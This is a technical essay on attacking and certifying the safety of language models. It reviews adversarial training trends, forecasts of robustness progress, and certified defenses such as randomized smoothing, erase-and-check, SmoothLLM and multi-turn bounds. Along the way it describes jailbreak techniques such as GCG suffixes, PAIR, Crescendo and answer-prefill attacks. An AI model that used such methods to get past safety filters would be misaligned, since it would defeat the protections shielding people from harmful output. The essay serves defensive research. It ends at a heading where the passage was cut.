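Later in 2024, MeanSparse, by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, raised the record to 75.28%. It suppresses small variations inside already adversarially trained networks, so the gain didn't require another giant training run. This modest improvement fits Bartoldson and colleagues' earlier argument that progress would have to come more from better methods than from scale.

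### Attack and defense in language models

Language models come in a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the end of the text. Their main model family, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

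Larger size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In contrast, more attack computation raised the success rate smoothly for every model and attack.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example takes more to process.

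Howe and colleagues then measured how much more computation an attacker needs when the defender uses more. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep a 2% success rate. If both sides keep doubling, the attacker gains ground. But for larger models, the whole curve relating attack computation to defense computation shifted in the defender's favour. Extrapolating beyond the models they tested, Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually require less computation than attack.

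The comparison is about growth in computation, and the totals look different. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a model's original training computation fooled undefended models about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender does this training only once, and it takes as much computation as attacking ten emails. But an attacker who finds one text that works on every request also has to do the computation only once, as the attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

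The training also failed to carry over to some changes in the attack. Large models trained against attack text at the end of a prompt kept most of their robustness when the text came 90% of the way through, but no model was reliably robust when the same kind of text came at the start. A certificate that covered insertions anywhere in the prompt would also hold at the start, and this wider coverage is the main thing a proof could add to adversarial training here.

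FAR.AI's 2026 tests found large differences between the safeguards of leading models. The tests did not measure how much each developer had spent on defense, so they can't confirm the trend that Howe and colleagues found.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best published score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (recognising actions in short videos). The 2024 results come from the essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, which gives that year's forecasts only approximately.

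| Benchmark | Forecast, June 2022 | Result | Forecast, June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 81% | 73.7% |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 32% | 87.9% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 68% | 90.0% |
| Video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 83% | 77.5% |

Forecasters expected robustness to rise by nearly 11 points between 2022 and 2024, but it rose by about 7. It didn't reach the level they predicted for June 2022 until 2023, and even MeanSparse's 75.28% is below their forecast for June 2024. They underestimated progress on MATH by much more than they overestimated it on robustness. In 2021 they predicted 21% for June 2023, and the result was 69.6%. They predicted 52% for 2025, but by then models were solving more than 97% of a subset of the problems.

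Percentage-point gains can mislead when one benchmark is nearer its ceiling than another, so it helps to compare the remaining errors. Between June 2022 and June 2024, the best model's error rate on MATH fell by three-quarters, from 49.7% to 12.1%, while the robust error rate on CIFAR-10 fell by a fifth, from 33.4% to 26.3%. If the highest achievable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues think, the avoidable errors fell by 30%, which is still much less than the drop on MATH.

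### Whether safety measures lag in general

After the first year, results had fallen short of the forecast only on robustness, and Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that capabilities seemed to be advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The 2024 results weaken that reading, because video recognition, an ordinary capability, was also 5.5 points below its forecast, compared with 7.3 points for robustness. The two benchmarks that beat their forecasts involve text, and the two that fell short involve images. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggests that researchers may have moved their effort from vision to language models after 2021. It also suggests that robustness is intrinsically hard, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs on which a model fails, and improving performance on ordinary inputs does little to remove those failures. The contest's results can't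 distinguish between these explanations.

It also had only one robustness question, about one small dataset, and none about monitoring, refusal training or certificates. So it supports only the narrow claim that robust image classification improved more slowly than informed people expected while language models improved much faster. A general rule about safety measures would need forecasts for many of them, preferably alongside forecasts for capabilities that attracted similar money and effort.

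The wider record of AI forecasts makes the contrast more striking, though their accuracy varied with who was forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

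In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found a similar ranking among several groups that made forecasts in 2022. In the first round of one tournament, superforecasters gave models only a 5% chance of passing 55% on MATH by 2024. The AI experts' median forecast in the same tournament was 80%, fairly close to the 87.9% that models reached.

People who follow AI closely can forecast even more accurately. The 421 people in a survey by the website AI Digest at the start of 2025 were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, they predicted 88% and models reached 80.9%. Their forecasts were much too low for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (62% against 82%), and for the leading labs' combined annual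 revenue, which they put at about half the true $30.4 billion. The SWE-bench Verified result shows that forecasters sometimes overestimate progress in capabilities too, so a single overestimate for robustness is weak evidence of a special pattern.

Even well-informed forecasts can become outdated quickly. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative by early March.

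### Trend lines and certified accuracy

The Hypermind contest had no questions about certified accuracy, but past results show how a simple forecast would have done. A straight line through the 2018 and 2020 results for bound propagation at 2/255 would have reached 80% in 2026, but the actual figure is 66.0%. On ImageNet, a straight line through the 2019 and 2022 results for smoothing at radius 0.5 would have passed 100% in 2025, when the new methods in the earlier comparison certified 60.6% and 64.0%.

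Straight-line forecasts also overshoot for capabilities after a sudden gain. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt noted that MATH scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would have taken them from 50.3% to 85.1% in a year. Because progress on benchmarks usually slows after an early rush, Steinhardt assumed 60% of that speed and forecast 71%. The result was 69.6%. Applying the same adjustment to bound propagation at 2/255 gives 72% for 2026, which is still 6 points too high. One accurate forecast doesn't establish 60% as a general rule, but certified accuracy at this radius slowed more than MATH scores did.

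Just before smoothing's jump, a trend line would have made the opposite mistake and predicted too little progress. From 2019 until diffusion denoisers arrived, better training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 56% to 57%. Extending that trend to 2022 would have predicted less than 60%, about 20 points below the actual result. To foresee the jump, a forecaster would have needed to look outside certification research, at how quickly image generators were improving.

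## Certificates for prompts

Randomized smoothing is the easiest certification method to apply to large language models because it needs only a model's answers, not its weights. Image certificates use Gaussian noise, which can't be added directly to text because a token can't change by a fraction. The noise could be added to the embeddings, but the certified radius would then be a distance in embedding space, not a number of words. Researchers therefore randomize the text itself by masking tokens (replacing them with a blank marker), substituting random ones or deleting some. They usually measure an attack by its ℓ0 distance, the number of tokens it changes.

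### From synonyms to masks

The first certificates for text covered small classifiers and lists of permitted word substitutes. If each of ten words has four substitutes, an attacker can choose from 5¹⁰ sentences, or almost ten million. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation to cover all such combinations at once, but these bounds are hard to scale to large models. SAFER, by Mao Ye and colleagues (2020), replaced words with random synonyms and averaged the classifier's answers, so it worked with any classifier, but it protected only against words on the synonym lists. RanMASK, by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, masked a fixed share of the words at random. Its certificate covers any replacement word, because a mask hides whatever word the attacker chose.

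This work was about classification, and its guarantees don't automatically extend to jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, describes a later defense that follows RanMASK's procedure. That defense's certificates cover only film-review sentiment and news topics, while its results against jailbreaks are measured success rates with no proof. Both older approaches have successors. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, certifies language models against synonym substitution, and *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths by random deletion at an adaptable rate.

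### The masking certificate

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to a safety detector, a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. The smoothed detector makes many copies of the prompt, masks each token in each copy with probability β, and runs the original detector on every copy. It flags the prompt if p, the share of copies labelled harmful, reaches a threshold τ.

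Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt. With probability β^d, the masks hide all d positions. The masked copy of the attacked prompt is then identical to the masked copy of the original, so the detector gives the same label. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − β^d, at least one of the attacker's tokens is visible. The proof assumes the worst about these cases, which is that the detector labelled every such copy of the original harmful and labels every such copy of the attacked prompt harmless. The score can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d:

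score after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

With p = 0.99, β = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the certified radius is six tokens. For six changed tokens, 0.9⁶ is about 0.531, so the score stays at or above 0.99 − (1 − 0.531) = 0.521 and the detector still flags the prompt. For seven, 0.9⁷ is about 0.478 and the bound drops to 0.468, which is below τ.

This example assumes an excellent detector, because masks with β = 0.9 hide nine-tenths of the text. They hide all of a 20-token request about 12% of the time, so unless the detector labels blank prompts harmful, the score can't exceed 88% and the radius falls to four tokens at most. A score of 99% is possible only for requests of 44 tokens or more, and the detector would have to recognise the harm in almost any fragment.

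Lighter masking makes the detector's task easier but quickly weakens the proof. Even with a perfect score of p = 1, the bound can't exceed β^d for d changed tokens. With β = 0.1 and a single changed token, it is at most 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 certifies nothing. A useful radius therefore requires either masking most of the prompt or setting a very low threshold.

### The knapsack view

Chen and colleagues derive the same bound from a knapsack problem, the problem of filling a bag of fixed capacity with the best selection of items. Each item is a possible masked copy. Its weight is the probability that it arises from the original prompt, and its value is the probability that it arises from the attacked one. The copies that the worst possible detector labels harmful have a total weight of p and the lowest total value possible at that weight.

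The solution is to take the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first. For masking, there are only two ratios. Copies that show a changed position can't arise from the attacked prompt, so their ratio is 0, and they fill up to 1 − β^d of the bag without adding to the score after the attack. All other copies are equally likely under both prompts, so their ratio is 1, and filling the remaining capacity adds an equal amount to that score, p − (1 − β^d), as before. With Gaussian noise, the same procedure produces the flat boundary in the proof by Cohen and colleagues.

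The procedure also handles random substitution, where noise replaces a token with any other in the vocabulary. This noise can turn an original token into the attacker's token by chance, so the original and attacked prompts share more noisy copies and the certificate can be stronger than with masking. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using twelve combinations of score and noise level. The radius differed in only one combination, where it was two tokens for substitution and one for masking.

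The bound is "black-box tight", meaning nobody can prove a better one from the score p alone, because any better bound would be false for some detector with that score. Chen and colleagues also describe a tighter version for detectors that only answer yes or no, but the calculation can grow exponentially and they did not use it in their experiments.

### Two tokens for a GPT-4o detector

The experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Four language models served as detectors, each instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Before the detector read a noisy copy, a diffusion model for text tried to restore the altered tokens. Each certificate used one million noisy copies and holds with 99% confidence. With β = 0.1 and an attacker who could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average certified radii were as follows.

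| Detector | Masking | Random substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Certificates can apply to large closed models such as GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI hasn't released. But they cover changes to only about two tokens, and even this depends on a threshold of 0.000046, which means the smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Suppose the original request scores 0.995, meaning 99.5% of its noisy copies look harmful. After two tokens change, the certificate guarantees a score of only 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.005, so the detector could miss the harm in 99.5% of the copies and the prompt would still count as certified.

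Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii at higher thresholds for six combinations of detector and noise. With masking, the average radius fell from 1.64 tokens to 0.89 at a threshold of 0.01, and to zero at 0.1. The number of samples also matters because each additional token requires a score much closer to 100%. At β = 0.1 and the original threshold, certifying one token requires a score just above 90%, two tokens 99%, three 99.9% and four 99.99%. Five tokens can't be certified at any score. With 10,000 samples instead of a million, the average radius was 1.39.

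Such a low threshold could cause false alarms on harmless prompts. To choose it, Chen and colleagues took a set of ordinary chatbot requests and made 100,000 noisy copies of each, and the detector labelled none of the copies harmful. This gives 99% confidence that, for any one of these requests, the true share of copies labelled harmful is below 0.000046. They point out that this isn't an independent test, because they used the same requests to set the threshold. The low threshold also means the detector needs a lot of computation. If a prompt's true share is just above the threshold, the detector needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of labelling even one of them harmful.

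A radius of two tokens is close to the useful limit for such short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker would have to change to make each request harmless, then subtracted one, which gave an average of 2.12. A larger radius may force the detector to flag a harmless prompt. This happened when they used GPT-4o instead of the diffusion model to restore masked tokens. The average radius rose to 2.76 because GPT-4o could guess the harmful words from context even when they were no longer in the prompt.

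A certificate close to this limit may still leave most attacks uncovered. The limit is based on the few token changes that would remove the harmful meaning, but an attacker can reword the request, changing many more tokens while keeping that meaning. The certificate also falls well below the limit on longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of the limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with masking at β = 0.25 was 6.84. At that noise level and threshold, the formula can't certify more than seven tokens.

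### The suffix result

Many automated jailbreaks add a suffix, a string of tokens at the end of a harmful request. For this case, Chen and colleagues added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied noise with β = 0.25 only to the tokens after the tenth. The Llama-3-8B detector reached an average radius of 6.41 tokens with random substitution and 6.57 with masking.

These figures count replacements within the noisy region, so they don't guarantee that the verdict will survive six added tokens. An added token would shift all the later ones, and the proof compares the two prompts position by position. More noise gives larger radii, up to infinity at β = 1, but the detector then has no information about anything after the tenth token. A suffix can't change the verdict in that case, even if a user makes a dangerous question harmless by adding "do not answer this".

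Chen and colleagues say that their bound is weak, mainly because the proof uses only the original prompt's score and so has to allow for the worst detector with that score. This weakens the bound more for text than for images. With Gaussian noise, a vote share of 60% is enough for a useful radius at a threshold of 0.5, while for text with β = 0.1, even 90% may not certify anything. They attribute this difference to the small overlap between the noisy copies of the original prompt and those of the attacked prompt. With β = 0.1 and three changed tokens, the overlap is only 0.1³, or one copy in a thousand.

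Because the bound is already tight for a known score, a better algorithm for the same problem won't improve it. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the detector, such as a Lipschitz limit or its scores on several related prompts. This information would rule out some of the implausible detectors that the proof has to allow, but the calculation may no longer have a simple solution. In a separate experiment, adaptive attacks reduced the robustness of most of the deterministic defenses that Chen and colleagues tested to nearly 0%.

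### Verdicts, first words and answers

All of these radii apply to a detector's output. Chen and colleagues also describe how to certify the first word of an answer or the answer itself, but the low threshold that makes the detector results possible doesn't work for either.

Many jailbreaks are designed to make the model begin its answer with "sure". The most likely token in a vocabulary of V tokens always has a probability of at least 1/V, so "sure" can't be the most likely first token if its probability is below 1/V. The certificate therefore has to show that the model avoids "sure" with a probability above 1 − 1/V, or 99.998% for 50,257 tokens. Because the masking bound can't exceed β^d, the masks would have to hide almost the whole prompt to reach that level. Even then, the proof would cover only attacks that rely on the model choosing "sure", and not those where the attacker writes the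 opening of the answer, as in the attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

To certify whole answers, the smoothed system would generate an answer to each noisy copy, and a judge would label it safe or unsafe. The score would be the probability of a safe answer, and the threshold would be the minimum probability that the certificate guarantees. A threshold of 0.000046 would make the guarantee useless. A guarantee of 99% would require β^d to be at least 0.99, so even for one changed token the masks would have to hide at least 99% of the prompt. The method also assumes that the judge is always right. Chen and colleagues report no certificates for first words or answers, and call the use of detectors an "ad hoc workaround".

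### Erase-and-check

A detector can get a much larger guarantee if the attacker can only add text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure called erase-and-check. To defend against suffixes, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter labels any of them harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

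The proof is that if an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the added tokens are. The certificate is deterministic if the filter is. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as an extreme form of smoothing by deletion, with a threshold so low that one harmful copy is enough to reject the prompt.

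For any suffix of up to d tokens, the procedure is therefore guaranteed to catch at least as large a share of attacked prompts as the filter catches of ordinary harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all 120 requests it was tested on. But they trained it on other requests from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on requests written differently. Even for similar requests, zero misses in 120 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%.

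Two variants cover attackers who can add text anywhere. One handles a single block of tokens at any position, including the start of the prompt, where Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained models were not reliably robust. The other handles tokens scattered throughout the prompt. The number of versions the filter has to check depends heavily on the variant. The table shows the numbers for a prompt that is 40 tokens long after the attack.

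| Tokens the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20 in one block anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 3 scattered | 10,701 |
| Up to 6 scattered | 4.6 million |
| Up to 20 scattered | 619 billion |

In tests on shorter prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to check for one block of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds to check for up to six scattered tokens.

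More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly rejected 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts and 611 checks would reject nearly all. Real errors are far from independent because the shortened versions resemble each other. With limits of up to 30 tokens at the end of the prompt, the Llama 2 version still accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts. For a block anywhere in the prompt, Kumar and colleagues could raise that version's limit only to 12 tokens before accuracy and speed became much worse. The DistilBERT version still accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts at 30 tokens, probably because they had also trained it on shortened versions of harmless prompts.

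The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker changes a single word of the request, because then no shortened version matches the original. It also covers only the filter's verdict, not whether the language model behind it answers a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise.

### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) set out to certify the generated answer. Their defense changes randomly chosen characters in several copies of a prompt and generates an answer to each copy. A judge labels the answers, and the defense returns one that agrees with the majority label. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a suffix, usually one that looks like gibberish, succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. The defense cut both figures to below 1% with eight or more copies. In a version with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, it also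 lowered the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning by about six points. Against PAIR, which uses a language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, the defense only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The accompanying theorem assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and works otherwise. Robey and colleagues then calculate the probability α that a noisy copy contains at least k changed suffix characters. A majority vote over several copies amplifies this probability. If α is 80%, for example, the attack fails on at least five of ten copies 99.4% of the time.

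The calculation is correct, but the attacker decides whether the assumption holds. A typical prompt in the experiments has 168 characters, so changing 10% means changing 16. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences may well still work after 16 typing errors. In that case k is larger than 16, so no copy can contain enough changes and α is zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* reaches the same conclusion about attacks that rely on meaning. The theorem therefore gives the probability of a safe answer for suffixes already known to be fragile, while the certificates for detectors cover every change within a stated radius.

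Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds even for GCG. As they changed more characters of a suffix, its success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. For Llama 2, the curve they fitted for k changed characters was

success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. At k = 6 the curve gives 4.4%, so they set ε to 5%. For a prompt of 240 characters, with a 100-character suffix and 10% of all characters changed, they conclude that ten copies are enough to defeat the attack with a probability of at least 95%.

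This version is more realistic but even further from a worst-case guarantee. The definition limits the success of one suffix, whereas the fitted curve describes average success over many. An individual suffix can be much sturdier than average, and an attacker can search for one that is. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, and they tested only two models with seven billion parameters each. The 95% figure is best read as a forecast for attacks like those they measured.

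### Certified Semantic Smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published radii for jailbreaks. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, keeps the system's instructions intact and hides a random share of the user's tokens by preventing the model from attending to them. It runs a version of Llama-3-8B on many copies of the prompt masked this way, then decides by vote whether to refuse or comply. Cheng and colleagues first trained the model on prompts with hidden tokens so that it could recognise a harmful request from fragments.

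With 70% of the user's tokens visible, the defense reduced the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM allowed 3.5% of the attacks and reduced accuracy to 74.3%. These figures measure performance against particular attacks and don't depend on any theorem.

The certificate is a separate claim, and it doesn't hold. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens in this setting. Their theorem requires the winning label's lead, as a share of the votes, to exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that a copy hides all the changed tokens and plays the same role as β^d above. But the last line of their proof gives 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by exactly 1. The proof's threshold is the correct one, because an attacker can move up to 1 − ρ of the votes from one label to the other,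 shrinking the lead by up to twice that amount.

With 70% of the tokens visible, a single changed token stays hidden with probability ρ = 0.3. The correct condition then requires a lead of more than 1.4, but even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1. The method therefore can't certify robustness to even one changed token, and the same is true with 50% of the tokens visible. The mistaken inequality can't explain the reported radius either, because it would allow at most seven changed tokens with 100,000 unanimous votes at the paper's confidence level.

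Cheng and colleagues also describe the result as a "deterministic certificate of safety". Their procedure estimates the vote from 100,000 random masks at 99.9% confidence, so a corrected certificate would be probabilistic. Checking every possible mask could make it deterministic for very short prompts. A 20-token prompt with 14 tokens visible has 38,760 possible masks, but the number rises to about 5.6 billion for a 40-token prompt with 28 visible.

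Even a corrected certificate would cover only the decision to refuse or comply, not the text of the answer, and only attacks that replace tokens. Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their threat model, but their proof compares prompts of equal length, position by position. A GCG suffix makes the prompt longer, so the proof wouldn't apply to GCG, the attack against which the defense did so well.

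Hiding more of the prompt would make some certificates possible. Under the correct condition, the method could certify robustness to at most one changed token with 30% of the tokens visible, and at most six with 10% visible. But the model's accuracy on the MMLU exams was only 34.2% with 10% of the tokens visible, compared with 67.9% with 70% visible.

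## The cost of certifying answers, conversations and agents

Computing a smoothing certificate takes roughly as much compute as running the model once on each noisy copy of the input. This may be practical when a small detector returns a one-word verdict for each copy, but not when a model writes a long answer for each. Conversations and agents need many certificates, and the combined guarantee is weaker than that of any single certificate.

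### The price of one certificate

Developers pay for language models by the token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* gives prices of $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that could serve as a safety detector.

A detector that reads 150 tokens, including its instructions, and replies with two costs 0.016 cents per run. If Fable 5.2 answers a 150-token prompt with 2,000 tokens, the answer costs 8.1 cents, and having the small model judge it adds 0.2 cents.

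| Noisy copies | Small detector, verdict only | Fable 5.2, long answer and judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00016 | $0.083 |
| 100 | $0.016 | $8.34 |
| 10,000 | $1.60 | $834 |
| 1,000,000 | $160 | $83,400 |

An ordinary check by the detector adds 0.2% to the cost of the answer. With the million copies that Chen and colleagues used to certify about two tokens, the check costs almost 2,000 times as much as the answer. With 10,000 copies, it still costs 20 times as much.

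Discounts have a limited effect on these costs. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and a similar discount would lower the cost of certificates computed before deployment. Reusing stored input saves little on a long answer, because output makes up 98% of the cost. Falling AI prices reduce the cost of certificates and ordinary queries in proportion, so a certificate that uses 10,000 copies will still cost about 10,000 times as much as the answer alone.

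### Smoothing models that answer questions about images

The obvious way to save money is to use fewer copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries this with models that write an answer to a picture and a text prompt. The paper studies an attack in which someone alters the picture so that the model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

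Smoothing needs a small set of possible outcomes to vote on, but a model can write practically unlimited different answers. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model, the judge, to label each answer harmful or harmless. They keep the text prompt fixed, add Gaussian noise to the picture and count the labels. If most answers are labelled harmless, the formula from image classification gives a radius within which no change to the picture can make "harmful" the majority label. The guarantee covers the judge's labels, not the text of the answers. In two other versions, the vote is between a robot's possible commands or between groups of answers with the same meaning.

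The judge can be wrong. If it mislabels a share ε of answers and labels a share q harmless, the true harmless share is

(q − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε).

For q = 90% and ε = 5%, this is 94.4%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the radius is valid even if the error rate is unknown, provided it is below 50%. But their proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmless and harmful answers at the same rate. Suppose 40% of answers are harmless and the judge labels all of them correctly but misses a third of the harmful ones. It then labels 60% of answers harmless, so the method issues a certificate even though most answers are harmful. The certificate guarantees the judge's majority verdict, but not that the verdict is correct.

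To reduce the number of copies, Seferis and colleagues worked out how the average radius depends on the number of copies n. If most pictures get a vote share above 70%, the radius is about

1 − 1.64z/√n

times what unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 at 99.9% confidence. That is 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. In tests on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000 copies and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy. Smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 copies, so this is the reduction of two to three orders of magnitude that the paper reports. Its description of the loss as "minimal" is generous, since half the radius is gone.

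Four A100 processors handled many copies in parallel, so certification with 100 copies took only 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. With 1,000 copies it took 38 seconds. Seferis and colleagues note that this time saving may disappear in a commercial service, where other users' requests fill the same processors. Certification with 100 copies still requires a hundred times as much computation, which costs $8.34 for the long answer in the table.

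The saving also doesn't carry over well to text. With the masking certificate at β = 0.1, if 100 copies all agree, we can be 99% confident that the score is at least 95.5%. That can be enough to certify against one changed token, but certifying against two requires a score above 99%. Seferis and colleagues leave robustness to text changes for future work.

### How guarantees compound over a conversation

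Suppose a model has at least a 95% chance of answering safely at every turn, whatever the attacker has written so far. The probability that it stays safe for k turns is then at least 0.95^k, which is 60% for ten turns, 36% for twenty and 8% for fifty. A 90% guarantee over twenty turns requires 99.5% at each turn. Showing this for a single turn at 99.9% confidence takes about 1,300 samples with no failures.

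The loss arises because each answer is guaranteed safe only with some probability. If a deterministic proof covered every possible turn, twenty turns would be as safe as one. But the probabilistic guarantees available for language models compound, and some systems are no safer than the product of their per-turn probabilities. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with no memory, where each turn is safe with the same probability regardless of what came before, so the chance that all k turns are safe is exactly that probability to the power k.

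Multiplication also assumes that a conversation is safe if each of its turns is. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a case where a filter approves every message while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. An attacker might ask for a dangerous procedure in harmless pieces, and certifying the filter's output on each piece would not prevent this.

### The multi-turn framework MTCR

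Liu and colleagues' framework, Multi-Turn Certified Robustness (MTCR), is designed to improve on plain multiplication in two ways. First, it treats different parts of a conversation separately. MTCR represents the conversation so far as an embedding and groups similar embeddings into clusters called modes. It then estimates the probability that a turn stays safe within each mode and the probability that a move between two modes is safe. The bound is the lowest product of these probabilities along any path the conversation could take.

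In the paper's example, a conversation has 17 turns within modes, each 98% safe, and three moves between modes, each 70% safe. The chance that the whole conversation is safe is then 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%. Treating all 20 turns as worst-case turns that are 90% safe gives 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. These numbers are inconsistent, because if a move is only 70% safe, the worst-case turn is at most 70% safe. The attacker may also be able to cause more than three moves. Separating the modes helps only when an attacker can't keep the conversation in its least safe part.

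The second improvement relies on a condition called persistence. The safety margin is the distance from the current embedding to the nearest unsafe one. A system is persistent if, against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. The system then stays safe for k turns with probability at least β^k. According to Liu and colleagues, this bound is better than plain multiplication when β is greater than p, the worst-case probability that a single turn is safe.

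By the paper's definitions, the probability of persistence (β) can't exceed the probability of safety (p), because persistence requires the next state to be safe and also to keep most of its margin. So β^k is never better than p^k. The experiments with Llama 2 put β at 79% and p at 78%. The true values can't be in that order, so the reversal must come from how they were estimated.

The formula that combines the two ideas has a similar problem. For a path with τ moves between modes, it equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by β^τ, so it can't exceed that bound. Yet after five turns, the paper reports 36% for the combined formula and 34% for modes alone. The difference is small, but it means the published figures don't follow from the theorems.

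Liu and colleagues tested six models on harmful requests from AdvBench. The table compares their bounds with the share of 100 attacked conversations in which every turn stayed safe.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
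| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

For Llama 2, the bound after twenty turns is 2%. The measured figures come from a simplified version of Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually works towards the harmful one. Liu and colleagues wrote the steps in advance, whereas the original attack adapts to the model's answers. They note that the original succeeds almost every time against deployed models in fewer than ten turns. The simplified attack is weaker, so its failure to break the bounds is little evidence that they hold in the worst case.

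Even a correct bound would cover only an attacker who changes at most five characters of a given message at each turn. One of the paper's examples of a permitted change, deleting the word "detailed", takes nine edits counting the space. Raising the limit to seven edits lowers the five-turn bound for Llama 2 to 24%.

### What "certified" means in MTCR

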